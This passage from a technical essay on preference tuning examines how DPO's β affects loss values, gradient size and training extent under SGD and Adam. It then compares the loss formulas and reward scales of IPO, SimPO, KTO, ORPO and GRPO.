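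The correction also makes the matched runs easier to understand. It divides the loss, and therefore the gradient, by β, so a learning rate of 0.001 at β = 0.01 corresponds to 10^(−5) with the corrected loss, as does 0.0005 at β = 0.02. The two UltraFeedback settings therefore have the same learning rate and differ only in β. When Kruzhilov trained them with the corrected loss, the length-controlled win rates were 49.4% and 63.4%, close to the 48.6% and 62.4% from standard DPO. A comparison on HelpSteer3, with eight seeds for each form of the loss, found no statistically significant difference on AlpacaEval 2 or IFEval. This is the result expected from the algebra, though it doesn't prove that the two forms are equivalent in practice.

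If two runs have the same standard loss, the one with half the β should have a corrected loss twice as far below zero. For example, the two pairs with a standard loss of 0.313 have corrected losses of −38.0 at β = 0.01 and −19.0 at β = 0.02. In a three-epoch, single-seed version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the final training losses were −17.5 and −9.0, close to the predicted factor of two.

This separation comes mostly from the difference in β. Multiplying each corrected loss by its β and adding log 2 gives standard losses of 0.518 and 0.513. When the standard losses are nearly equal, the corrected losses must differ by about the ratio of the βs, whatever the policies are like. The corrected loss therefore adds no information for a reader who already knows the standard loss and β.

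It also does not make losses fully comparable across β, as Kruzhilov claims. The table shows scores for one unchanged policy at several values of β, using the margin of 4 from the earlier invented pair.

| β used for scoring | Standard loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.127 | −1.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.513 | −1.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.673 | −1.98 |
| approaching 0 | 0.693 | −2 |

The corrected loss hardly depends on β when scaled margins are small, which is an improvement, but it does depend on β when they are larger. For example, a policy with a margin of 100 has a corrected loss of −38.0 at β = 0.01 but −28.3 at β = 0.02. Because the standard loss is convex in β, the corrected loss of a fixed policy rises with β, whether the margins are positive or negative. It is therefore slightly biased in favor of runs with a small β.

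### Scoring every run at β = 1

The validation loss at β = 1 that Kruzhilov computes for every run avoids this problem. It leaves out the reference model:

−log σ(log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)).

The formula uses neither the training β nor the reference model, so a policy has only one value on a given set of pairs. This makes the metric a sounder basis than the corrected loss for comparing runs across β.

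Dropping the reference model changes where the loss curve starts. In the invented pair, the chosen answer starts 8 below the rejected one in log-probability and ends 4 below, so the loss at β = 1 falls from 8.00 to 4.02. The final loss is still far above 0.693, the value for two equally probable answers, because the rejected answer is still more probable. With the reference model, the loss at β = 1 would have fallen from 0.693 to 0.018.

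The log-probabilities of two whole answers often differ by tens of units. With β = 1, a pair that the policy ranks correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing to the loss, so widening the margin further barely lowers it. A pair that the policy ranks wrongly adds roughly the full difference. The average loss therefore depends mostly on the worst-ranked pairs, and in many of these, the chosen answer is probably much longer than the rejected one.

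Even so, it works reasonably well as a measure of the margin. Kruzhilov tuned Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3 with 14 values of β and one learning rate, and recorded each run at the checkpoint where the loss at β = 1 was lowest. Four of the settings are useful here:

| Training β | Loss at β = 1 | Average margin | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | 11.45 | 73.3 | 0.611 |
| 0.01 | 11.55 | 75.1 | 0.540 |
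| 0.001 | 13.46 | 28.1 | 0.353 |
| 0.04 | 13.23 | 29.4 | 0.130 |

The runs with β = 0.0015 and β = 0.01 had almost the same average margin and almost the same loss at β = 1. The runs with β = 0.001 and β = 0.04 also had similar margins and losses, but one policy was 2.7 times as far from the reference model as the other. Computing every loss at β = 1 puts the runs on one scale, but two policies with the same margins on the held-out pairs can still write quite different text.

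If the curve should start at log 2, a simple alternative is to keep the reference model and score every policy with the same β, chosen small enough that typical scaled margins are around 1.

### A larger margin can go with worse answers

In the main UltraFeedback comparison, the final validation losses correspond to corrected losses of −17.2 at β = 0.01 and −8.6 at β = 0.02. The run with β = 0.01 had the lower corrected loss, but its win rate was about 14 percentage points worse. Kruzhilov does not present the correction as a way to find the better model, and his experiments were meant to check the algebra. He reports no win rate for the untuned model, so we can't tell whether the run with β = 0.01 improved on it a little or became worse.

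The corrected loss isn't a reliable measure of movement either. In the HH-RLHF run with β = 0.005, it rose from −11.9 after two epochs to −6.5 after six because the policy's margins on the held-out pairs were getting worse. The policy was still moving away from its starting point over that period, with KL divergence increasing from 2.7 to 4.1 per token, but someone looking only at the loss curve could think it was moving back.

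Moving further from the reference model sometimes helps. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that the average answer got longer as β got smaller, in both dialogue and summarisation. After adding a length penalty, the researchers could compare runs at β = 0.05 and β = 0.01 with runs without the penalty at β = 0.5 whose answers had the same average length. The runs with the smaller β had moved further from the reference model and had higher win rates.

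These results may be compatible with Kruzhilov's. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarisation models at seven values of β and found that the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. A policy that has moved further from the reference model therefore tends to be better before the peak and worse after it. A loss that keeps falling as the margin grows doesn't indicate where the win rate peaks.

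Comparing only runs with the same β is a cleaner test, because the corrected loss and the standard loss then rank them in the same order. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* reports this comparison for five sizes of Qwen3, ranking the learning rates within each β by validation loss and by average score over eleven benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that the run with the lower loss always had the better score. The correlations were −0.67, 0.33, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.67, from the smallest model to the largest. Each β had only a few learning rates, so no single figure is precise. But the correlations were not consistently high, as they should have been if the dependence on β were the main reason that validation loss predicts quality badly.

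### How widely the matched runs apply

The dependence on βΔ follows from the formula, so it holds for any model and optimiser. Only experiments can show how often real runs reach the same loss with different policies, and that evidence is much narrower. Kruzhilov's models had at most about 4 billion parameters, and he trained them all with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Only the main UltraFeedback comparison had more than one seed. It was also the only one of the four with win rates, which all came from a single judge model. The 14-point gap is large compared with the variation between seeds, but it could shrink or change sign with another model or data set.

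All the matched pairs also used SGD, whereas most preference tuning uses AdamW. AdamW divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, which largely cancels the factor of β in it. By Kruzhilov's analysis, the cancellation is nearly complete for β between 0.01 and 0.2, the range most developers use. Two AdamW runs with different β and the *same* learning rate should then behave much like his matched SGD runs. If they do, an ordinary sweep over β could produce such pairs without anyone adjusting the learning rate, and the problem would be more common than his specially chosen settings suggest. He has not tested whether the loss curves of such AdamW runs coincide.

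## How does β change the speed and extent of training?

The matched runs needed different learning rates because β also affects the size of each training step. Differentiating the loss, log(1 + e^(−βΔ)), with respect to the margin gives

gradient = −β · σ(−βΔ).

The gradient is negative, so lowering the loss raises the margin. β appears twice in the gradient, with opposite effects. A large β inside the sigmoid makes a pair's weight shrink sooner, so training on that pair effectively ends at a smaller margin. The β in front of the sigmoid multiplies every step. A small β therefore lets the margin grow further, but more slowly.

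At the first step, Δ = 0 and the gradient is −β/2. Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 shrinks the gradient from −0.05 to −0.005. With plain SGD, this has the same effect on the first step as cutting the learning rate tenfold.

The gradient for the model's parameters is this number times the rate at which Δ changes with each parameter. All runs start from the same model, so they have the same initial rate, and the initial gradient divided by β should be constant. Kruzhilov checked this by tuning Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3 with SGD and a learning rate of 0.0002, using five seeds. The ratio stayed constant to within about 2% as β rose twentyfold, from 0.0005 to 0.01.

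Rafailov and colleagues included the factor of β in the gradient formula of the original DPO paper, but their commentary is about the weighting of pairs. Most related methods have the same factor. IPO is an exception because it penalises the squared distance between the margin and a target of 1/(2β). Its initial gradient is −1/β, so a smaller β makes the first steps larger.

### Where training stalls

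Kruzhilov models the end of training with a tolerance, τ. A pair stops learning once the size of its gradient falls below τ, which stands for everything that brings a real run to a halt: noise, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting β · σ(−βΔ) equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

Δ* = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

With τ = 0.0006, the stopping margin Δ* is about 424 at β = 0.002, 464 at β = 0.00275 and 275 at β = 0.01. It rises and then falls because the logarithm grows quickly at first, but at larger β the division by β has the greater effect.

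The formula gives zero at β = 2τ, which is 0.0012 here. Below that value, the starting gradient of β/2 is under the tolerance, so the model predicts no learning. Kruzhilov calls this region the dead zone. Δ* peaks where its derivative with respect to β is zero. With x = β/τ − 1, this condition becomes log x = 1 + 1/x, whose only solution is x ≈ 3.59, so the peak is at β ≈ 4.6τ.

The table compares these predictions with Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 sweep, which used the same learning rate for every run. The measured margins are averages over held-out pairs.

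| β | Predicted stopping margin | Measured average margin | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28.1 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.003 | 462 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75.1 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 29.4 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12.3 | 0.01 |

Training moved the model furthest from the reference model at an intermediate β, so a smaller β did not always mean more movement. The KL divergence was only 0.04 at β = 0.0005, rose to 0.35 and then 0.83 as β increased to 0.002, peaked at about 1.00, and fell to 0.54 at β = 0.01.

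The measured margins are much smaller than the predicted ones, but this is not a serious problem, because the formula gives a ceiling for a single pair and the measurements average over pairs that vary widely. How the margin changes with β is a better test of the formula. From β = 0.0015 to 0.04, the measured margin stays between 26% and 33% of the prediction, which is a good fit for such a crude model. By β = 0.3 the ratio has risen to 59%, so the measured margin declines more gently than predicted. The position of the peak can't be used to test the formula, because Kruzhilov used it to estimate τ.

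### Stuck or slow?

The dead zone is the weakest part of the model. A run with β = 0.001 should have learned nothing, yet its KL divergence was 0.35, higher than the 0.29 Kruzhilov measured at β = 0.02. He accepts that the zone isn't absolute and suggests that random updates and finite-sample effects cause the extra movement.

A simpler explanation is that these runs were learning slowly and ran out of steps. While σ(−βΔ) is still close to ½, the margin should reach roughly

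½ · β · g² · H,

where g is the sensitivity of the margin to the parameters and H is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Kruzhilov's figures are g ≈ 250 at the start of training and H ≈ 0.91. These give a margin of 14 at β = 0.0005 and 28 at β = 0.001, and the measured values were 16.2 and 28.1. The agreement is probably better than the estimate deserves, since g changes during training, but it needs no tolerance and no random drift.

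Noise from the random choice of pairs in each batch is also unlikely to stall a run at the start. β scales that noise and the useful part of the gradient by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratio between them. Telling a slow run from a stuck one is useful in practice because more steps help only the slow one.

The peak doesn't depend on a tolerance either. With a fixed learning rate, the noise-free growth equation given earlier for the matched runs becomes

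βΔ + e^(βΔ) − 1 = β² · g² · H.

The margin is then largest when βΔ = 2. With the same figures as before, the peak is a margin of 164 at β ≈ 0.012. That margin is close to the measured 152, but the measured peak was at a β about four times smaller. Growth in g explains part of the difference. So in any run of limited length where β scales the steps, the margin should rise and then fall as β increases, but neither simple model predicts the β at which it peaks.

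### When a smaller β does permit more movement

Most later work still treats β as a limit on how far training moves the model. For example, *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) associates low values with aggressive updates and high values with conservative ones.

They are correct for values of β above the peak. In the HelpSteer3 sweep, the KL divergence fell with each increase in β from 0.003 to 0.3, by a factor of about 100 in total. The common range of β, 0.01 to 0.2, is entirely above the peak.

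However, a larger learning rate can shift the peak towards smaller β, because it has much the same effect as giving small-β runs more time to catch up. Kruzhilov's runs on HH-RLHF, where the learning rate was five times higher, show some sign of this. The policy with β = 0.001 fitted the held-out pairs substantially better than an earlier run with β = 0.01, the reverse of the order on HelpSteer3. The model and the data also differed, so the learning rate may not fully explain the reversal.

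The usual reading also holds when the step size no longer includes the factor of β. With SGD, one way to remove that factor is to make the learning rate proportional to 1/β, which is equivalent to training with the corrected loss. Training then stops when σ(−βΔ) = τ, so the stopping margin is a constant divided by β. The dead zone and the peak disappear, and halving β doubles the margin.

β affects how far a model moves from its reference model, but it doesn't fix the distance. In the 2024 overoptimisation experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the final KL divergence clearly depended on β, but a 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher divergences than the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models at the same settings.

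### Why Adam hides the factor

Most developers never see the dead zone because they don't use plain SGD. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If β multiplies every gradient, it scales the numerator and the denominator equally and cancels. AdamW differs only in how it applies weight decay, so β cancels there too.

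The cancellation is not quite complete, because Adam adds a small constant ε, usually 10^(−8), to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Write each gradient as β times h, where h is everything else. The size of the step is then

learning rate × m / (√v + ε/β),

where m and v are the running averages of h and h². The threshold is β = ε/√v. At that value the step is half its full size, and far below it the step shrinks in proportion to β, just as in SGD. Far above it, β has almost no effect.

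Kruzhilov estimated the threshold from training logs. For Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, it fell from about 6.5 × 10^(−7) early in training to 4.4 × 10^(−8) at the end. On HH-RLHF, it started at 1.1 × 10^(−5) for Mamba-2, which has a different architecture. Even with that highest estimate, steps at β = 0.01 are only about 0.1% smaller than they would be with ε = 0.

These threshold estimates may be too low. Kruzhilov also trained Qwen3-4B with AdamW for six epochs at several tiny values of β. By the estimate, steps at β = 10^(−6) should have been about 60% of full size at first and nearly full size later. But the policy trained at that value stayed close to the reference model throughout, while the one trained at β = 0.001 clearly learned. A likely reason is that the estimate uses a root-mean-square gradient over all parameters, which a minority with large gradients can dominate. A typical parameter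 would then have a higher threshold. This hardly matters for common settings, because even if the threshold for Qwen3-4B were a hundred times higher, β = 0.01 would still be about 150 times above it. A larger ε narrows that gap, as does gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient.

The optimiser may also explain why the usual interpretation went unchallenged. Rafailov and colleagues ran the original DPO experiments with RMSprop, which also divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, and they used β = 0.1 by default.

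Adam can change the overall size of the step, but it can't cancel the effect of β on the relative weights of the pairs. *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives this effect for a SimPO-style loss, and it also holds for DPO. If one pair has a margin of +50 and another has −50, the wrongly ranked pair has 1.6 times the weight of the other at β = 0.01 and about 150 times at β = 0.1. A large β therefore concentrates training on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong.

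Adam also leaves the loss formula unchanged, so the loss still doesn't measure how far the model has moved. Early in training, when Adam makes the steps most similar across values of β, a larger β steepens the loss curve mostly through its direct effect in the loss formula.

### Choosing β to suit the data

The best β also depends on the preference pairs. Wu and colleagues showed this in 2024 by tuning Pythia models on two versions of the HH-RLHF data. The first kept the original pairs, whose answers are often similar in quality. The second replaced each rejected answer with text from a 2.8-billion-parameter model, which widened the gap in quality. GPT-4 then compared the tuned models' answers with the chosen answers in the data. On the original pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On the pairs with a larger gap, a higher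 β tended to help.

They responded with a method, β-DPO, that changes β for every batch:

β = β₀ · [1 + α(M − M₀)].

Here β₀ is the ordinary setting, usually 0.1, M is the batch's average scaled margin, M₀ is a running average of M, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. The method also drops 20% of each batch, tending to keep pairs with typical margins. For the three Pythia models, the full method raised win rates from 26.2% to 30.2%, from 42.8% to 48.7% and from 51.5% to 57.1%. The changing β accounts for only part of these gains. Without the filter, it added about 1 percentage point for each of the two smaller models and 3.7 for the largest.

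Wu and colleagues intended a higher β to make updates more cautious on easy batches. But β · σ(−βΔ) increases with β as long as the scaled margin is below about 1.28, so for many pairs the immediate effect is a larger step. An adaptive optimiser can't remove this effect, because it averages gradient sizes over many batches and β-DPO changes β from one batch to the next. The method may therefore work partly by varying the step size, but the experiments did not isolate this effect.

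On a mixture with 40% large-gap pairs, setting β separately for each pair lowered the win rate to 16.8%, from 29.2% with ordinary DPO. Setting β for each batch raised it to 34.9%. Wu and colleagues attributed the drop to extreme values of β, which gave some pairs disproportionate updates.

Their large-gap data were artificial, but later evidence also suggests that the best β depends on the data. When *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* swapped one ordinary preference data set for another, the best β changed for four of the five Qwen3 models. It tested only three values of β in that comparison, with one seed each.

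### Sweeps at one learning rate

With SGD, changing β at a fixed learning rate also changes the step size. If the runs with the smallest β do badly, the cause may be too little training rather than too weak a penalty. For example, the KL divergence of 0.04 in Kruzhilov's run at β = 0.0005 could be mistaken for a sign of careful restraint, but the policy would probably have kept moving with more steps. Scaling the learning rate by 1/β keeps the first step the same size in every run.

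With AdamW and β between 0.01 and 0.2, that correction would do harm. Adam already removes the factor, so scaling the learning rate by 1/β would make the steps at β = 0.01 twenty times as large as those at β = 0.2. A fixed learning rate is a fairer starting point, but the best learning rate may still differ between values of β, and *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* recommends searching over β and the learning rate together.

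The same confusion can arise with any coefficient that scales the gradient. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) studies a family of losses in which raising a coefficient λ enlarges the gradient by a factor unrelated to the pairs. The researchers rescaled the loss so that its initial gradient matched DPO's. Without this rescaling, comparing values of λ would partly have meant comparing learning rates.

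## Can losses be compared between different tuning methods?

Raw loss values from different tuning methods are not comparable, even when the policy and the preference pairs are the same. Each method has its own loss formula, with a different starting value, lower bound and units. These differences are easy to miss when the losses share a label. TRL's DPO trainer offers 15 types of loss, according to Hugging Face, and logs all of them as "loss". It can also combine several types in a weighted sum, which has another starting value.

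### Six formulas

IPO (identity preference optimisation) sets a target for the margin, and SimPO (simple preference optimisation) averages log-probabilities per token and uses no reference model. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, rather than pairs of answers. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) adds a preference term to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning happen in one stage.

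In the formulas below, d is an answer's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, and Δ is d for the chosen answer minus d for the rejected one. The variable a is the answer's average log-probability per token under the policy, and o is the corresponding log-odds, log(e^a / (1 − e^a)).

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βΔ) |
| DPO with label smoothing ε | −(1 − ε) log σ(βΔ) − ε log σ(−βΔ) |
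| IPO | (Δ − 1/(2β))² |
| SimPO | −log σ(β[a(chosen) − a(rejected)] − γ) |
| KTO | 1 − σ(β[d − z]) for a good answer; 1 − σ(β[z − d]) for a bad one |
| ORPO | −a(chosen) − λ log σ(o(chosen) − o(rejected)) |

In SimPO, γ is the margin by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. In KTO, z is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. For methods that use a reference model, the next table assumes that tuning starts from that model. A nat is the unit for quantities measured with natural logarithms.

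| Method | Starting value | Floor | Unit | Role of β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0 | nats per label | multiplies the margin |
| DPO, 10% smoothing | 0.693 | 0.325 | nats per label | multiplies the margin |
| IPO | 1/(4β²), or 25 at β = 0.1 | 0 | squared nats | sets the target margin, 1/(2β) |
| SimPO | depends on the model and γ | 0 | nats, shifted by γ | multiplies the per-token gap |
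| KTO | 0.5 | 0 | none; each answer scores between 0 and 1 | sets how quickly the loss levels off |
| ORPO | depends on the model and λ | 0 | nats per token plus λ × nats per label | none in the original method |

The table illustrates the differences using the invented pair from earlier. The chosen answer has 25 tokens and went from −50 to −51, and the rejected answer has 20 tokens and went from −42 to −47. For KTO, the table treats the pair as one good and one bad answer and sets z to zero.

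| Method and settings | Loss before tuning | Loss after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.513 |
| DPO, β = 0.1, 10% smoothing | 0.693 | 0.553 |
| IPO, β = 0.1 | 25 | 1 |
| KTO, β = 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.451 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 0.5 | 0.854 | 0.635 |
| ORPO, λ = 1 | 2.637 | 2.574 |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | 2.064 | 2.093 |

Every row shows the same change in the same policy. The IPO loss falls by 96%, the DPO loss by 26% and the KTO loss by 10%. The ORPO loss rises at λ = 0.1 because the chosen answer became slightly less probable and the preference term has too little weight to offset this. The ORPO loss falls when λ is above about 0.39.

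### IPO and label smoothing have a best margin

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, who introduced IPO, objected that if one answer always beats another in the data, the DPO optimum gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. IPO's loss instead reaches its minimum at a finite target margin, which is 5 at β = 0.1 and 50 at β = 0.01.

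An IPO loss can rise because the policy has pushed the margin past its target. At β = 0.1, the target is 5, and a margin of 12 gives a loss of 49, almost twice the starting value, although the policy has moved a long way in the right direction. A margin of −2, which means the policy has moved in the wrong direction, gives the same loss. The average margin or the reward accuracy will usually distinguish the two cases.

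A loss of zero doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks a pair wrongly if the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than the target margin. In the invented pair, the chosen answer starts 8 below the rejected one, so a policy that meets the target of 5 exactly narrows the gap to 3 but still ranks the rejected answer higher.

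Even the name "IPO loss" covers several quantities. In the conference version of their paper, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues multiply the square by the regularisation coefficient, which makes the starting value 1/(4β), or 2.5 at β = 0.1. They also drop a constant in the derivation. In a version without the coefficient, keeping that constant would make the curve start at 50 and bottom out at 25, without changing the training. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes another variant that averages log-probabilities over the answer instead of summing them. The invented pair's margin of 4 then becomes 0.21, and its loss is 22.9 instead of 1.

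Multiplying the IPO loss in the table by β² gives (βΔ − ½)², which starts at 0.25 for every β. The rescaled loss still isn't comparable with the DPO loss, because it is a squared distance and the DPO loss is a log-likelihood.

Label smoothing gives DPO a best margin too. Kruzhilov lists its gradient with respect to the margin as β(σ(βΔ) − (1 − ε)), which is zero when the policy's implied probability for the chosen answer equals 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, that is a scaled margin of log 9, or 2.2, and the loss there is

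−0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325.

Beyond that point the loss rises again, and it exceeds 0.693 above a scaled margin of about 6.9. So a smoothed run with a loss of 0.40 is close to its minimum, while an unsmoothed run with the same loss can still decrease much further.

The same setting can also mean something else. TRL has a "robust" loss type that uses the label-smoothing value as the probability that a label is wrong, and corrects for it so that the expected loss equals the loss on clean labels. Working out that correction gives

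[(1 − ε) · loss(Δ) − ε · loss(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε),

where loss is the ordinary DPO loss. This also starts at 0.693, but it has no floor. At ε = 0.1 and a scaled margin of 10, it is about −1.25. A negative value on such a chart is not a bug.

### SimPO, ORPO and KTO

A loss has a fixed starting value only when it compares the policy with the model that training started from. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, describe a class of losses that includes DPO and KTO. A defining property of this class is that the loss is constant when the policy and the reference model are identical. SimPO and ORPO lack this property, so their first logged value depends partly on the starting model.

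SimPO's loss starts at log(1 + e^γ) when the model gives both answers the same average log-probability. That is 0.97 at γ = 0.5 and 1.70 at γ = 1.5, so a SimPO curve that starts above 0.693 is normal. The loss also doesn't come from a valid probability forecast of the labels, because with tied answers and γ = 0.5, the formula gives each answer a 38% chance of winning, and the two chances add up to only 76%.

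SimPO's β is usually much larger than DPO's. The documentation for torchtune, PyTorch's tuning library, gives a typical range of 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, whereas DPO runs often use 0.01 to 0.1. Most of the difference arises because SimPO averages over tokens, while DPO sums over them. If both answers are 200 tokens long, multiplying the per-token average by 2 is the same as multiplying the total by 0.01.

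LN-DPO averages over tokens but keeps the reference model, so it separates the effect of averaging from the effect of removing the reference model. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested β values from 1.0 to 3.5 for LN-DPO, from 1.0 to 2.5 for SimPO and from 0.01 to 0.5 for DPO. LN-DPO needs a large β even though it has a reference model, and its loss still starts at 0.693.

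ORPO's first term is the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen answers. It usually dominates the total, and it can't reach zero in practice because no model can predict real text perfectly. An ORPO curve can therefore fall steadily while the model learns to imitate the chosen answers but hardly learns to tell them from the rejected ones. Plotting the two terms separately shows whether this is happening. The names of the settings can also mislead. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, warn that some software uses the name "beta" for λ, which weights the second term and has nothing to do with a reference model.

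The size of a loss can mean little when comparing methods. ASFT, a close relative of ORPO, has a loss that is provably never lower than ORPO's for the same policy and the same λ. Ranking the two methods by loss would therefore put ORPO first even before any model was trained.

KTO's loss is bounded, so a few confident mistakes distort its average much less than they distort DPO's. An answer on the wrong side by a scaled distance of 3 has a KTO loss of 0.95, while a DPO pair that is wrong by the same amount has a loss of 3.05.

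The starting loss of 0.5 assumes equal weights for good and bad answers. In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good answers and raised the weight on the rest to 13.33. By the formula, the loss then starts at about 1.06. The loss on an answer can also change with the other examples in its small batch, because the software estimates z from mismatched prompts and answers in that batch.

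Published descriptions of KTO also differ. Kruzhilov's table of objectives has −log σ where the original has 1 − σ, which would make the starting loss 0.693. When Ethayarajh and colleagues tried a logarithmic version, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 53.5% to 42.5%.

Scoring every policy with one formula, as suggested earlier, helps only partly. An IPO policy that hits its target on every pair has a scaled margin of exactly 0.5. Under the DPO formula with the same β, its loss is 0.474, far above that of a DPO policy that ranks the same pairs with scaled margins of 3. Both policies rank every pair correctly relative to the reference model, and the IPO policy's loss is higher only because IPO targets a smaller margin. Reward accuracy, or the loss after fitting a scale to each run's margins, gives a fairer comparison.

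### Policy-gradient losses

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own answers, so there is no fixed set to score. A reward model or a program scores each answer, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The loss is designed to produce the right gradient, and its value doesn't measure performance.

An answer's reward doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so training can change only how often the policy writes that answer. The gradient of the average reward is the average, over sampled answers, of the reward times the gradient of the answer's log-probability. Programmers define the loss as the negative of an expression with that gradient. Many expressions have the same gradient but different values, so the loss's value is close to arbitrary.

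Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for training models to reason, is the clearest example. For each prompt:

1. The policy writes a group of answers, and each receives a reward.
2. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage. Advantages in a group always sum to zero.
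3. Each token's loss is minus its probability ratio times the answer's advantage, plus β times an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model. In the formula that Hugging Face gives for TRL, the ratio is the token's probability divided by a frozen copy of the same number. Its value is exactly 1, but its derivative is the gradient of the log-probability.
4. If every answer has equal weight, the advantages cancel in the average. The printed loss is β times the KL estimate.

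At the start, the policy matches the reference model, so the loss is zero. As the policy learns, it moves away from the reference model and the loss rises. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which give advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. If later answers earn 10, 10, 9 and 9, the advantages are the same, so the rise in average reward from 0.5 to 9.5 doesn't affect the part of the loss calculated from advantages.

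New users often take this for a fault. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user reports a training log in which the reward and gradient are non-zero but the loss is zero at every step. A reply gives the explanation above and notes that the user's KL divergence was rising, from about 0.0004 to 0.0006. If β were 0.04, a divergence of 0.0006 would add 0.000024 to the loss, which rounds to zero at four decimal places. With β = 0, the loss would stay at zero for the whole run, apart from rounding error, however much the model improved.

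The cancellation happens only if all answers have equal weight. In one version of its documentation, Hugging Face averages the loss over each answer's tokens and then across answers, so the weights are equal. In another, it averages over all the tokens in the group to avoid a length bias, so longer answers count for more. With this second method, if a good answer has 100 tokens and an advantage of 1, and a bad one has 300 tokens and an advantage of −1, the loss without the KL term is −(100 − 300)/400 = 0.5. If the lengths are swapped, the loss is −0.5. The loss could therefore fall just because the better answers are getting longer relative to the worse ones.

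For the policy term to stay at zero, each update also needs a fresh set of answers. Some runs make several updates on the same answers, and the ratio then compares the current policy with the one that generated them. If the ratio reaches 1.1 for a good answer and 0.9 for an equally long bad one, the policy term is −0.1. It returns to zero with the next set of answers.

*The post-training instrument cluster*, a practitioner's guide to training metrics, warns that a GRPO loss can fall as the model gets worse and rise as it gets better. The warning is sound, but the guide wrongly attributes the rise to clipping, a limit on how much credit an update gets for changing an answer's probability. In the clipped loss described in the documentation for Swift, a training library, clipping stops a good answer from lowering the loss further but doesn't make the loss rise. The KL penalty is a simpler explanation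 for a rising loss in a run that is going well.

### Reward scores have no common zero or scale

In reinforcement learning, the average reward is a more useful curve than the loss, but it can only be compared between runs that use the same reward model and prompts.

Most reward models are trained under the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so their scores have no natural zero. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing in the model's fit, and that constant can differ from prompt to prompt. The average score may therefore be higher on one set of prompts than on another for reasons unrelated to the answers.

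The scale of a reward model's scores depends on its training data. Suppose judges prefer one style of answer to another 75% of the time in one data set and 90% of the time in a second, where they are more careful. A reward model that fits the first data set scores the two styles log 3, or 1.1, apart, and one that fits the second scores them log 9, or 2.2, apart. The same improvement in a policy would look twice as large on the second model's chart. If one answer wins every time, the best-fitting gap is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that regularisation keeps the gap finite in practice, so the scale also depends on how the developers trained the reward model and when they stopped.

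Percentage differences in reward are even harder to interpret, because they depend on where the reward model's scale places zero. Ahrabian and colleagues report that SimPO's best average reward was 2.7% higher than DPO's 1.6, a gap of about 0.04 points. If the reward model had scored every answer 10 points higher, the same gap would be 0.4%.

The scale of the rewards also affects how strongly the KL coefficient β constrains the policy. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so β = 0.05 can be a strong penalty with one reward model and a weak one with another. GRPO mostly avoids this because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale.

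When only the saved models remain, the best way to compare the runs is to generate answers to the same prompts and score them all with one reward model, preferably one that neither run trained on. If the scores come from two different reward models, subtracting the starting model's average score from each curve and dividing by the standard deviation of the starting model's scores gives both curves a common zero and unit, though the two reward models may still give high scores to different qualities.

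### Comparing the methods themselves

Neither losses nor rewards settle which method is better, so researchers compare the models' answers. A fair comparison is difficult because the best settings for one method may be poor for another. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times DPO's, and that values of β that work well for one method don't necessarily work for the other.

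Early work often focused on the formulas. In 2024, for example, Tang and colleagues proposed a general form for DPO-like losses based on convex functions. Gorbatovski and colleagues' 2025 comparison is more useful for deciding whether the choice of method matters. They started eight methods from the same supervised model and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. ORPO and ASFT originally had no β, so they added one.

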